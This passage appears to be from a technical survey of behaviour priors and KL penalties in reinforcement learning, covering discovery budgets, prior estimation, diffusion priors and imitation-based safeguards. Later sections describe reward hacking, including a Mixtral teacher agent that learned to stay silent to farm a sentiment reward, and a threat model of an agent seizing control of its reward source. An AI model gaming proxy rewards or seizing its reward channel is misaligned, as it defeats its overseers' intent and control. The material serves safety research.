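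This count explains why larger groups did worse on the same budget. A run of 102,400 attempts makes 25,600 groups of 4 but only 400 groups of 256. With 5% of locks changed, the hammer can succeed in about 1,280 of the groups of 4 but only about 20 of the groups of 256, so the larger groups cannot produce 35 successes. Nine of ten runs with groups of 4 learned to switch, compared with one of ten with groups of 256. When the researchers showed the same 400 puzzles eight times each, all ten runs with groups of 256 learned to switch.

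With more training, agents also found some actions that had looked out of reach. With the switch at 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs succeeded when given four to eight times the budget, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. By the same count, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for even odds of success. Whether training discovers an action or only sharpens existing habits therefore depends on the budget as well as the prior. Splitting the same budget into eight fresh starts reduced the number of successful runs from nine of ten to three of ten.

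The researchers repeated seven of their tests under thirteen training recipes, their own and twelve variations, for a total of 910 runs. They varied the learning rate, the optimiser, the form of GRPO and the model's size, from 1.3 to 85 million parameters. Under every recipe, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or distinct puzzles, but how many successful groups were needed changed. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimiser required two to three times as many, and a strong KL penalty about one and a half times as many. Model size made no detectable difference. A model counted as having learned an obstacle if its probability of switching rose by more than 5 percentage points. The KL result therefore shows how easily a new action gets started, not how far the penalty lets it spread.

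The figure of 35 applies only to this world and recipe. A single curve fitted to all thirteen recipes could predict the results of a left-out recipe that fell within the range of the others, such as one with a higher learning rate, but not one outside it, such as one with a lower learning rate or a new model size. The count also underestimates success when puzzles repeat often, because q rises as the model practises. The puzzles involve only one kind of discovery, and all thirteen recipes use versions of GRPO.

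An initial study of OLMo-3-7B, an openly available language model with ordinary pre-training, did not test the count. After one failure, the final version of the model switched tools 95% of the time where its prior for the usual tool was weak and 74% where it was strong. But it won only 60% of the games in which nothing had changed, and most of its losses came from invalid actions, so the researchers could not train it on the puzzles. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash* that reward training in other language models removed access to more correct solutions than it added, though researchers dispute how general this is.

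### When the prior is mistaken

Even if an agent receives evidence against its prior, the prior's form determines whether that evidence can change its behaviour. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study this in *Alignment by Socialization*, using a theoretical model of evolution. A lineage is a population of copies of one agent. In each situation, every copy takes either a task action, which completes its job, or a conduct action, which follows a rule against completing it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for all copies. Copies that chose the rewarded action multiply, and the rest leave no descendants.

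The lineage grows fastest in the long run when the share of copies taking the task action equals the frequency with which humans reward it. Regret, the growth lost under any other split, equals the KL divergence from the reward frequencies to that split.

A designer who believes that humans never reward the task action in some situation can build in b imaginary observations of the conduct action being rewarded and one of the task action being rewarded. After n real encounters, with the task action rewarded in k of them, the share of copies that take the task action is (1 + k)/(1 + b + n). A larger b makes the prior stronger, and an infinite b makes it an absolute prohibition.

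Brennan and colleagues prove that if the designer is wrong and humans sometimes do reward the task action, expected regret still falls to zero with experience for any finite b, and the lineage survives. They also prove that under a prohibition, the lineage dies out the first time humans reward the task action, which happens after 20 encounters on average if they reward it 5% of the time.

Correcting a finite prior can still take a very long time. When b is 10,000 and the true frequency is 5%, the expected share is about 0.5% after 1,000 encounters and 2.5% after 10,000. Survival also depends on the model's assumption of infinitely many copies. With 100 copies and 139 encounters, Brennan and colleagues calculate a survival probability of 92% for b = 1 but 0.1% for b = 10,000, about the same as under a prohibition.

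A designer who is nearly certain can avoid some of this delay by putting 99% of the prior on "humans never reward this" and 1% on learning the frequency from experience. The first encounter where the task action is rewarded rules out "never", and the lineage then learns quickly. After 100 encounters its expected regret is 0.007 nats, compared with 0.18 for b = 10,000. But with only 100 copies, that first encounter usually comes when no copy is taking the action, and the lineage still dies out.

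Strong priors work better when the designer is right. If humans never reward the task action, copies with b = 1 are expected to break the rule 4.5 times in 139 encounters, with one decision at each. With b = 10,000, the expected number of violations is 0.014, and under a prohibition it is zero.

The model leaves out the difficulty of discovery, because the lineage learns which action humans rewarded even if no copy took it. As Brennan and colleagues note, the model's prior also differs from a KL penalty. Evidence gradually outweighs the prior's imaginary observations, whereas a penalty with fixed α is as strong after a million successes as after one. The fatal effect of a prohibition depends on the all-or-nothing rule for reproduction. If copies that refuse a rewarded task still leave some descendants, refusing every time can be the best policy even where humans occasionally reward the task.

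### Why a narrower search can be worth it

Because the probabilities of individual actions multiply over a sequence, a prior can put an unfamiliar technique out of reach and make a familiar one easy to find. With 50 possible actions at each of ten steps, an agent choosing at random would perform one particular sequence about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. If a prior gives each correct action a probability of 50%, the agent performs the sequence about once in 1,024 attempts. A prior that gives each correct action 5% still makes the sequence some 9,500 times as likely as random choice does, while one that gives each only 1% makes it about a thousand times less likely.

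Demonstrations have let agents learn tasks that were infeasible to learn through exploration alone. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) used them to skip random trial and error on robot tasks. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) describes an agent that solved tasks on which standard methods found no reward in billions of steps. The agent also far outperformed a policy trained to imitate the same demonstrations, so they helped it without limiting it to what imitation could achieve.

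An agent can get some of this benefit without being permanently pulled toward a prior. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, the agent started each attempt from a chosen point in a recorded game, which left a shorter sequence of actions for it to find with ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021) let a hand-written controller guide a robot's early exploration and gave the learned policy more influence as it became more certain. The robot learned faster and ended up performing substantially better than the controller.

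Removing the reference can also narrow what an agent does. In the chess experiment, a program trained without any penalty came to play one opening line 99.9% of the time. On the hardest puzzles, its typical probability of playing the whole solution fell from the prior's 20% to 1%. With the prior-to-policy penalty, that probability rose to 24%.

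## How the prior is learned and where it misleads

The worked examples so far took the prior's probabilities as given. In practice, researchers estimate them from recordings, and a bad estimate can undo the benefit of a well-chosen pull strength. Plain behavioural cloning counts every recorded action equally, whether it helped or did harm, so if a log contains three clumsy grasps for every good one, the prior favours clumsy grasps by three to one.

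### Keeping only what worked

Siegel and colleagues faced this problem in 2020 with a robot arm that they wanted to train purely from stored data, without new trials. Their remedy, the advantage-weighted behaviour model, adds one factor to the cloning objective. They cut the recordings into snippets and maximise the average over snippets of

Σ f(Rₜ − V(sₜ)) · log π₀(aₜ|sₜ).

Rₜ is the discounted reward from step t to the end of the snippet, plus the estimated value of the situation in which the snippet ends. V(sₜ) is the estimated value of the agent's current policy in situation sₜ. Rₜ − V(sₜ) therefore estimates how much better the recorded behaviour did than the agent would do on average. The function f is 1 when this difference is zero or positive, and 0 otherwise. If f were always 1, the formula would be ordinary cloning. V rises as the agent improves, so the filter passes nearly all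 the data at first and only the best snippets by the end. Using an exponential for f instead of a step made no significant difference. The agent then maximises its estimated value while keeping its average KL divergence from this prior within a fixed limit.

The main test used seven simulated block tasks, from reaching for one block to stacking it on another and moving the arm away. The data came from a training run that switched between the tasks at random, so the recorded actions often conflicted. On the full stacking task, the agent scored 77.9 with the weighted prior, 53.5 with a plain clone as its prior and 0.2 with no prior. On their own, the weighted prior scored 47.3 and the plain clone 3.5. The plain clone was therefore very useful as a restraint, even though it could hardly stack anything itself. Without a restraint, an agent that learns from a fixed log easily overrates actions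 missing from the log, and it has no new trials to correct the error.

The prior mattered much less for reaching, where all three agents scored between 178 and 183. In two of four simulated locomotion tests, the same algorithm scored higher without a prior than with the weighted one (892 against 843 for a walking figure, 599 against 539 for a hopping one). On a real arm, the original training took more than 200 hours. Using only the log of that training, the new method relearned all seven tasks to a similar standard in less than 12 hours.

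*Behavioral Priors and Dynamics Models* (2021) uses a smoother filter that weights each recorded action by exp(estimated value/η). A smaller η makes the filter stricter. Its agent averaged 77.5 on nine standard datasets, compared with 35.5 for an older method with an unweighted prior and 31.7 for cloning alone. But this agent also trained in a simulator learned from the data, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the weighting.

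In these experiments, the reward that filtered the recordings also scored the agent. If that reward is a flawed proxy, filtering makes the prior a weaker safeguard. In the earlier example, the prior gave 90% to the usual act, 9.9% to an improvement and 0.1% to a hack, with proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 5. Smooth weighting multiplies these probabilities by exp(reward/η), and the KL penalty then multiplies them by exp(reward/α). For a single decision, this is the same as keeping the plain clone and lowering the KL penalty's coefficient from α to α′, where 1/α′ = 1/η + 1/α. With η and α both at 1, α′ is 0.5, and the hack's probability rises from 4.5% with the plain clone to 64.6% with smooth weighting.

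Suppose the step filter is applied when the agent's current value equals the prior's average proxy reward of 1.10. It drops the usual act, and the refitted prior gives 99% to the improvement and 1% to the hack. This raises the prior's expected true reward from 1.09 to 1.93, better than any value of α achieved in the earlier table. But its average proxy reward also rises, to 2.03. Once the agent's value reaches that level, a second round of filtering would drop the improvement too and leave only the hack, which would be disastrous. There is no way to tell from the proxy reward that filtering should stop after one round.

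### Choosing the prior's inputs

A driving log shows both how people steer and where they were going. Designers who want to hold the steering habits fixed but leave the destination open can withhold the destination from the prior. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) describes this method, and Tirumala and colleagues developed it further. The penalty becomes KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x_D)), where x is everything the agent receives and x_D is the part that the prior also receives. In both papers, the prior learns from the agent's own solutions during training, not from recordings. If it had all the agent's inputs, it could copy the agent, and the penalty would vanish. Without the goal, it becomes a default policy that averages the agent's behaviour across all goals.

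One experiment used a simulated walker, the "ant", which had to push a box to one target and then walk to another. Each part earned 10 points, and completing both earned a bonus of 50. Most agents got stuck on the easier part, walking to their target without discovering that pushing the box to its target also earned points. The researchers varied what information the prior received. With only the ant's joint positions and velocities, the prior learned to roam in all directions. When they added the position of the box, it learned to push the box around, and when they added the targets instead, it learned to walk towards targets. Agents learned fastest with the prior that received body and box information, and more slowly with one that received everything. For tasks that involved only walking, body information alone tended to work best.

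A prior that isn't given the goal still penalises some goal-directed choices. When a simulated humanoid followed a series of targets, its divergence from a prior given only information about its body jumped each time a new target appeared and it had to turn, then fell as it settled into an ordinary walk. The penalty therefore falls almost entirely on changes of course.

The prior's architecture also limits what it can learn. Tirumala and colleagues trained priors on a navigation task in which some sequences of targets were more common than others. They then ran the priors, without further training, on a task that rewarded one of the likelier sequences of four targets. Only the prior with memory had learned which targets tend to follow which, and it scored 82.00 points on average. The prior without memory scored 33.94, even though it received an extra signal showing how much of the sequence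 it had completed.

Giving a prior more inputs does not always help, however. In *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022) fitted priors to demonstrations by scripted controllers, then froze the priors. In one set of 4,000 demonstrations, the controller went through two corridors of a maze in random order. A new agent then had to go through two corridors in a set order, rewarded only at the end. In another set, the controller stacked two blocks with the lighter on top, and the new agent had to stack four by weight. A perfect score was 1 in the maze and 4 with the blocks.

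| Inputs of the prior | KL from the imitated policy, maze (nats) | Maze score | Block score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 0.81 | 0.00 | 2.05 |
| Plus 1 step of history | 0.22 | 0.80 | 3.13 |
| Plus 10 steps | 0.12 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Plus 20 steps | 0.11 | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| Learned selection from 20 steps | 0.16 | 0.92 | 3.36 |

The prior given the longest history imitated the demonstrations best but was among the least useful on new tasks. Salter and colleagues prove that extra inputs can only improve the achievable fit, but can also only increase the gap between the inputs in the demonstrations and those in the new task. Twenty steps into a new task, the agent's history resembles nothing in the demonstrations. Their method gives the prior the full history but trains it to ignore most of it, and the trained prior relied mainly on recent actions.

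A prior can steer an agent away from intended behaviour if designers withhold information that good conduct depends on. If drivers at a junction stopped 40% of the time, because the light was red, and drove on 60% of the time, because it was green, a prior that does not receive the light's colour gives driving on a 60% probability in both cases. At a red light, an agent that always drives on is 0.5 nats from this prior and one that always stops is 0.9 nats away, so the penalty favours running the light. If the prior does receive the colour, and one in a thousand recorded drivers facing a red light ran it, an agent that always runs the light is 6.9 nats from the prior and one that always stops is almost no distance away.

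Missing inputs do more harm when the prior can only represent a single bell curve. In an example from Tirumala and colleagues, the right action is −1 (left) or +1 (right), depending on a light that the prior does not receive. If the two actions are equally common, the best-fitting bell curve is centred on 0, which is never right, and has a variance of 1. Its density at 0 is 1.65 times that at either correct action. On a simulated box-pushing task, the agent's average divergence from a single-curve prior was 11.35 nats, compared with 2.64 from a prior that could represent several peaks.

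### False certainty where there are no data

The most serious fault that Rudner and colleagues found concerns the width of the curve. For continuous actions such as joint movements, the usual prior was a neural network that outputs a mean μ₀ and a variance σ₀² for each situation. The agent's policy is another bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². To find the KL divergence between them, take the average of log π(a) − log π₀(a) over the agent's actions. Leaving out the constant that both logarithms share, the average of log π(a) is −log σ − 1/2. The average of log π₀(a) is −log σ₀ − (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²), because the agent's actions lie at an average squared distance of σ² + (μ − μ₀)² from the prior's mean. Subtracting gives

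KL(π ‖ π₀) = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2.

The pull on the agent's mean is α times the derivative of this expression with respect to μ, which is α(μ − μ₀)/σ₀². At a given distance from the prior's mean, the pull is therefore inversely proportional to the prior's variance. If the agent's mean is 0.5 away, the squared-distance term is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. If reward increases by g for each unit the agent's mean moves away from the prior's mean, the agent stops at a distance of gσ₀²/α, where the pull equals g, so reducing the prior's variance to a tenth also reduces this distance to a tenth.

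The pull towards the prior is stronger where the prior's variance is small, which is reasonable only if the small variance means that the demonstrators agreed. Cloning fits the prior only to recorded situations, so elsewhere the variance is whatever the network happens to output. Rudner and colleagues plotted the variance for a simulated hand opening a door. It was small along the demonstrations and fell to almost zero away from them, where it kept falling as training continued. The pull was therefore strongest in situations where the prior's mean was little better than a guess.

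One experiment measured the effect of a narrow prior on simulated walking tasks. It used a prior whose mean action achieved 60% of the best possible performance and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients in training grew enormously, and the agent learned more slowly or its performance collapsed. Still smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. Because the variance was the same in every situation, the experiment shows the harm done by a narrow prior in general, not by one that narrows only away from the data.

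### A prior that widens away from the data

The remedy was to replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an action from the recorded actions in similar situations. The variance of its prediction is larger when the current situation is less similar to the recorded ones. If there is only one recorded situation and its action is treated as exact, the variance is v(1 − ρ²), where v is the variance before any data and ρ is the similarity between the current and recorded situations, from 0 to 1. At a similarity of 0.99 the variance is 2% of v, and at 0.1 it is 99% of v. The agent therefore stays close to the expert's behaviour in situations similar to the demonstrations and is free to explore in others.

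On the door task, with 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success, an agent with this prior reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 steps. The best earlier method needed four times as many steps. Another comparison isolated the effect of the variance by giving every prior the same mean, which opened the door about 80% of the time on its own. With the Gaussian process's variance, the agent reached nearly 100%. With variances from neural networks, including those produced by two common techniques for estimating a network's uncertainty, it never got above 20%, far below the success rate of the mean alone, and later got worse.

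All the neural-network priors in this comparison already had a minimum variance of about 0.01. This stops the penalty from becoming infinite, but it does not make the prior wider where its mean is unreliable. At a variance of 0.01, departing from the mean by 0.5 gives a penalty of 12.5 nats, whether the mean is a bad guess or good expert advice. Raising the minimum to 1 would cut the penalty to 0.125 nats in both cases, so the agent would also lose the expert's guidance. Rudner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prior for variety during cloning. This helped a little, but the variance was still higher near the demonstrations than away from them.

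On one walking task, the Gaussian process worked as well from one demonstration of 1,000 steps as from 15 demonstrations. It also lengthened each round of training on that task, from 12 seconds to 16 with 1,000 recorded steps and to 47 with 15,000. The reward was sound in the tasks that produced these results. When the reward is flawed, a prior that is very unsure in new situations does little to stop the agent from misbehaving in them.

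### Diffusion and flow policies

In work first published in 2021, Rudner and colleagues criticised priors that were single bell curves. Much robotics research has since moved to diffusion and flow models, as *Efficient Diffusion Policy Fine Tuning with Latent Noise Representation Bridging* (2026) recounts. *From Prior to Pro* (2026) explains how both turn random noise into an action that fits the situation. A diffusion policy removes the noise in many small steps, while a flow policy moves it along a learned velocity until it becomes an action. Different noise can lead to different actions, so such a prior can produce actions that go left or right without favouring the useless middle.

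A diffusion policy can still be falsely certain in unfamiliar situations, at least when it is trained on few demonstrations. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained one to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different position. When they put the cup between recorded positions, the robot almost exactly replayed one of the neighbouring movements instead of blending them. When they showed its cameras unfamiliar images, such as pictures of a cat or a dog, it also replayed recorded movements, mostly the same one or two. They say that much larger datasets might lead to real generalisation. They did not use the policy as a reference for reinforcement learning, but a penalty based on it would presumably pull an agent towards these movements in situations where they make no sense.

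He and colleagues also built a simple lookup table that finds the training image most similar to the current image and replays its movement. For small datasets, it performed as well as the diffusion policy and ran about 300 times faster. It also raises a warning when the nearest training image is too different. Designers could use this warning to weaken the pull in unfamiliar situations, much as the Gaussian process does automatically.

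Wagenmaker and colleagues built the closest recent counterpart to the Gaussian process, a diffusion-model prior that they widen where demonstrations are scarce. They say a prior has coverage c if it gives every action at least c times the probability that the demonstrator gives it. At c = 0.05, an agent sampling from the prior may need 20 times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a particular action. They prove that widening improves the guaranteed coverage without making the prior perform worse than a plain clone of the demonstrator. But their robots used the prior as a source of actions to try, so the results do not show how it would work as the reference in a penalty.

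Computing that penalty is harder for a diffusion policy, because there is no simple formula for the probability of the final action. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) instead adds up the KL divergences of the individual noise-removal steps. This sum is never smaller than the divergence between the final actions, so a prior that nearly always produces the same action still pulls the agent very strongly towards it. The sum can also be larger, which penalises the agent for reaching the same action through different intermediate steps. *MIFLOW* (2026) trains its reference on the agent's own recent behaviour, so the reference does not keep the agent close to any behaviour that people recorded.

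Some researchers avoid the penalty. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the cloned policy stays frozen and the agent chooses only the policy's starting noise. *WarmPrior* (2026) uses a method of this kind and reports success rates above 95% on Transport, the hardest task in a standard set of robot benchmarks. Like the support-only methods described earlier, choosing the noise limits which actions the agent can take but not how often it takes a rare one, such as a hack, unless the designers also penalise unusual noise.

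## Why closeness to an imitation can still allow reward hacking

Even a carefully fitted behaviour prior only approximates the people whose recorded behaviour it imitates. An agent can therefore stay close to the prior and still do things they would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this is true even for an ideal imitator with plenty of data, and that a capable agent could exploit it to earn almost as much proxy reward as an unrestrained one.

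### Close to the prior but far from the person

The trusted person follows policy τ, the prior π₀ imitates τ, and the agent follows policy π. Cloning makes KL(τ‖π₀) small, and the penalty keeps KL(π‖π₀) small. Designers also want KL(π‖τ) to be small, but the first two do not guarantee this because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, under which the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third.

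Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin. Suppose the trusted coin τ never lands heads, while its imitation π₀ lands heads 1% of the time. The imitation is good by the usual measure, since KL(τ‖π₀) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. If an agent π copies the imitation exactly, KL(π‖π₀) is 0, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because the agent sometimes shows heads and the trusted coin never does. An agent that always shows heads is only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the imitation.

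The fault lies in what cloning measures. A clone scores very badly if it gives almost no probability to something people do, but it loses hardly anything by giving 1% to something they never do. Reward training can then raise that 1% if the action earns enough proxy reward. (Total variation distance, another measure of departure, would be worse, as Cohen and colleagues show, even with a perfect prior.)

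### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues test whether a better imitator would bring the 1% down to zero. They use Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no real computer can run. It assigns every program that could have produced the recorded behaviour an initial weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. After every recorded action, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to that action, then rescales the weights. The imitator's prediction, written ξ, is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

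Suppose one of these programs describes a human driver accurately. A slightly longer program acts like that driver until it snows, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. If the recordings contain no snow, the two programs make identical predictions about them, so the recordings don't change the ratio of the programs' weights. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. The imitator therefore gives some probability to the entire reward-seeking plan when it first snows.

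Theorem 1 of the paper makes this general. Let h be the history so far, and let E be a kind of event that has just happened for the first time. U is the score that the agent maximises over its lifetime, between 0 and 1, and K(·) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Then for any value v below the best achievable expected score, there is a policy π that scores more than v and satisfies

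KL(π‖ξ) ≤ [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))] · ln 2 nats.

This divergence covers everything the agent does from then on, whatever it observes. The published statement divides by ln 2 where the proof supports multiplying, which makes the bound looser but still true. The constant d is the length of the code for a search through possible plans and a few if-statements. K(U) is small if the score is a sum of rewards. The last term is there because the code must specify the value the search has to reach before it stops. Since v can be any number below the optimum, we can choose one that makes v·ξ(h) easy to describe. Even if ξ(h) is about 2^(−1,000,000), a few dozen bits are enough to specify a value within 1% of a given target.

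The proof modifies every program in the mixture so that it behaves as before until E happens, then follows π. This adds at most Δ bits to each program, where Δ is the sum in square brackets, so each modified program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original. A modified program and its original make the same predictions until E first happens, so the ratio of their weights is still the same at that point. The originals' weights add up to one, so the modified programs have a total weight of at least 2^(−Δ), and all of them now predict π. The imitator therefore gives any future course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it, which limits the divergence to Δ ln 2.

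The agent incurs the penalty for this switch only once, as with the boat's turn into the lagoon. If Δ is 20 bits, the total divergence is at most 13.9 nats.

Twenty bits is optimistic, however, because a program that searches for good plans would be much longer in any ordinary programming language. At 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats. The theorem shows that a budget above its bound is unsafe if near-maximal proxy reward is bad, but it does not show that a budget of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent whose surest way to maximal reward is to seize control of whatever issues the reward. If the reward were right, the same theorem would be encouraging, since an agent kept close to the prior could still find excellent solutions nobody had recorded.

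### Why more recordings barely help

The number of recorded actions does not appear in the bound. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events unrecorded. For example, after a winter of recorded driving, the agent can no longer use the first snowfall as its trigger and needs a more complicated event.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "step number T has arrived", which first happen at step T. Such an event is simple to describe if T is, and some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions.

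The next such number could be extremely far away, so this alone might be little cause for concern, but there are also simple milestones nearby. There is always a power of two between any step and the step twice as far along, and describing it takes little more than writing down its exponent. The exponent is about 20 near step one million and about 40 near step one trillion, which takes roughly one more bit to write down. This millionfold increase in experience therefore raises the bound by only about 0.7 nats.

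An agent can also wait for such an event without using any of its KL budget, as long as it copies the prior until then. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model trained to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and an unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. After each reply from the student, a small classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The prior was Mixtral's prediction of what the teacher would write.

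A fixed penalty per token did not work well. Either the agent found a strategy that earned so much reward that the penalty hardly mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never started to improve. The researchers instead gave the agent a total KL budget for each episode and built a network that sets how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

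With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Silent turns use few tokens, so the agent could collect this reward many times in one episode, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so the agent could continue with almost no further penalty. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it still used nearly all of that budget to move in that direction.

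GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The margins of error were between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Prior against 10-nat agent | Prior, 84.7% | Prior, 71.0% |
| Prior against 20-nat agent | Prior, 88.7% | Prior, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

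The total budget determines whether the agent can switch to a strange pattern, even if the average per token seems strict. Over 256 tokens, a budget of 20 nats averages only 0.08 nats per token. The researchers halved this average by retraining the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets. The 10-nat agents fell silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents did so more often. The average also depends on how long the episode continues after the switch, so it can fall while the behaviour gets worse.

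The experiment does not confirm one step of the argument, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem relies on near-optimal policies being simple because a short program can search for them, but silence is simple whether or not it earns the most reward. Mixtral is also only a rough stand-in for an ideal imitator.

It is also unclear how much of the failure came from errors in the imitation. An agent that always does something the prior does once in 22,000 conversations is 10 nats from the prior. The researchers find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with nothing. They are probably right, but they did not measure this, and they had no agent restrained by the behaviour of real teachers for comparison. Even with a perfect prior, a budget of 20 nats would let an agent always do something that real teachers do once in 485 million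 conversations. Some of the drift may therefore come from a generous budget rather than a faulty imitation.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but changing the prior. They take the new prior from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which introduces an imitator that acts on its own only to the extent that its plausible models of the demonstrator agree.

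The imitator ranks its candidate models by their current weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least c times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The threshold c lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller c keeps more models. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model ν gives it:

ν_c(a|h) = min ν(a|h).

If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

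Suppose two models of a driver remain plausible at an unfamiliar junction. One predicts a 70% chance of stopping, a 30% chance of slowing down and no chance of accelerating. The other predicts 50%, 30% and 20%. The pessimistic imitator stops 50% of the time, slows down 30% of the time, never accelerates on its own and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. An ordinary imitator that weighted the models equally would accelerate 10% of the time.

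The guarantee requires the true demonstrator τ to be among the candidates, with some initial weight w(τ). If c is less than δ·w(τ), then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, τ is never dropped from the kept models. In that case the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so KL(π‖ν_c) is at least KL(π‖τ). Any agent within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and cannot do anything the demonstrator would never do. This solves the problem with the coin. But if the demonstrator performs some hack one time in a thousand, the penalty for always performing it may still be as low as 6.9 nats.

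Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite. The imitator may therefore never stop asking, but it asks less and less often. In a toy test, it learned to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agent, starting with 531,441 candidate models of the travel agent's habits. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked the travel agent 487 times on average, and no client left because of unsuitable choices. The theoretical limit for this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful for a run of that length.

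The biggest drawback is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for realistic behaviour, so Cohen and colleagues ran no experiment with it. Designers must also guess w(τ) to set the threshold, and a real person is unlikely to match any candidate model exactly. In a very unfamiliar situation, there may be no action that has positive probability under every kept model. Every action then has infinite divergence, and the agent can only stop or ask.

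The method also limits what the agent can achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect it to perform somewhat above the human level but short of the best possible. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. A further objection there is that people can reward more than they would do themselves, since someone might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps that no person would have taken. AlphaGo's 37th move raises the same conflict, but the problem is more severe for the pessimistic imitator, because a single plausible model that gives a move zero probability is enough to exclude it.

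### Attempts at something practical

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that already runs on existing models, although it does not present the method as an approximation of the pessimistic imitator. The method picks one of k models at random, samples a candidate output from it, and computes the probability that each model gives that output. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejected candidates, it gives no answer. When s and R are both 1, it produces each output with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it, which is the pessimistic rule for a fixed set of models.

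Kalai and colleagues prove that their method's risk of a bad output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, even if no one knows which models those are. In a small test with s = 2, three sources generated images for 30 prompts, and one source secretly encoded a card number in its images. The method never returned one of these images. It gave no answer for 37% of prompts when R was 1, and answered every prompt when R was 4.

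Long texts are much harder because even harmless language models rarely give similar probabilities to the same long answer, so the method would almost never produce an answer. Models trained on the same recordings may also be wrong in the same ways about what people might do. Cohen and colleagues think a group of models could be a step towards their imitator, but they are reluctant to endorse this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

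*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses uncertainty about new events as a safeguard. Its agent has no KL penalty. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world also allows a reward of −L, for some large L. When something simple happens for the first time, the model must give some probability p that every later reward will be −L. The expected value is then at most 1 − (L + 1)p. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to −1 or lower, which is certain once p reaches 2/(L + 1).

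They prove that the agent's own optimisation never causes an event E before a mentor has caused it, if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C) for some constant C. Each extra bit of complexity in E doubles the L that designers need. This agent is also not computable, and it avoids simple new events equally whether they would be good or bad. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent that can consult a mentor can both avoid catastrophe and achieve high reward in environments where some mistakes are permanent. None of these works tests a pessimistic imitator as the reference in reward training.

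### Rare errors of enormous size

Even with a perfect prior, a KL penalty can fail if the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. It calls X heavy-tailed if the chance that X exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0.

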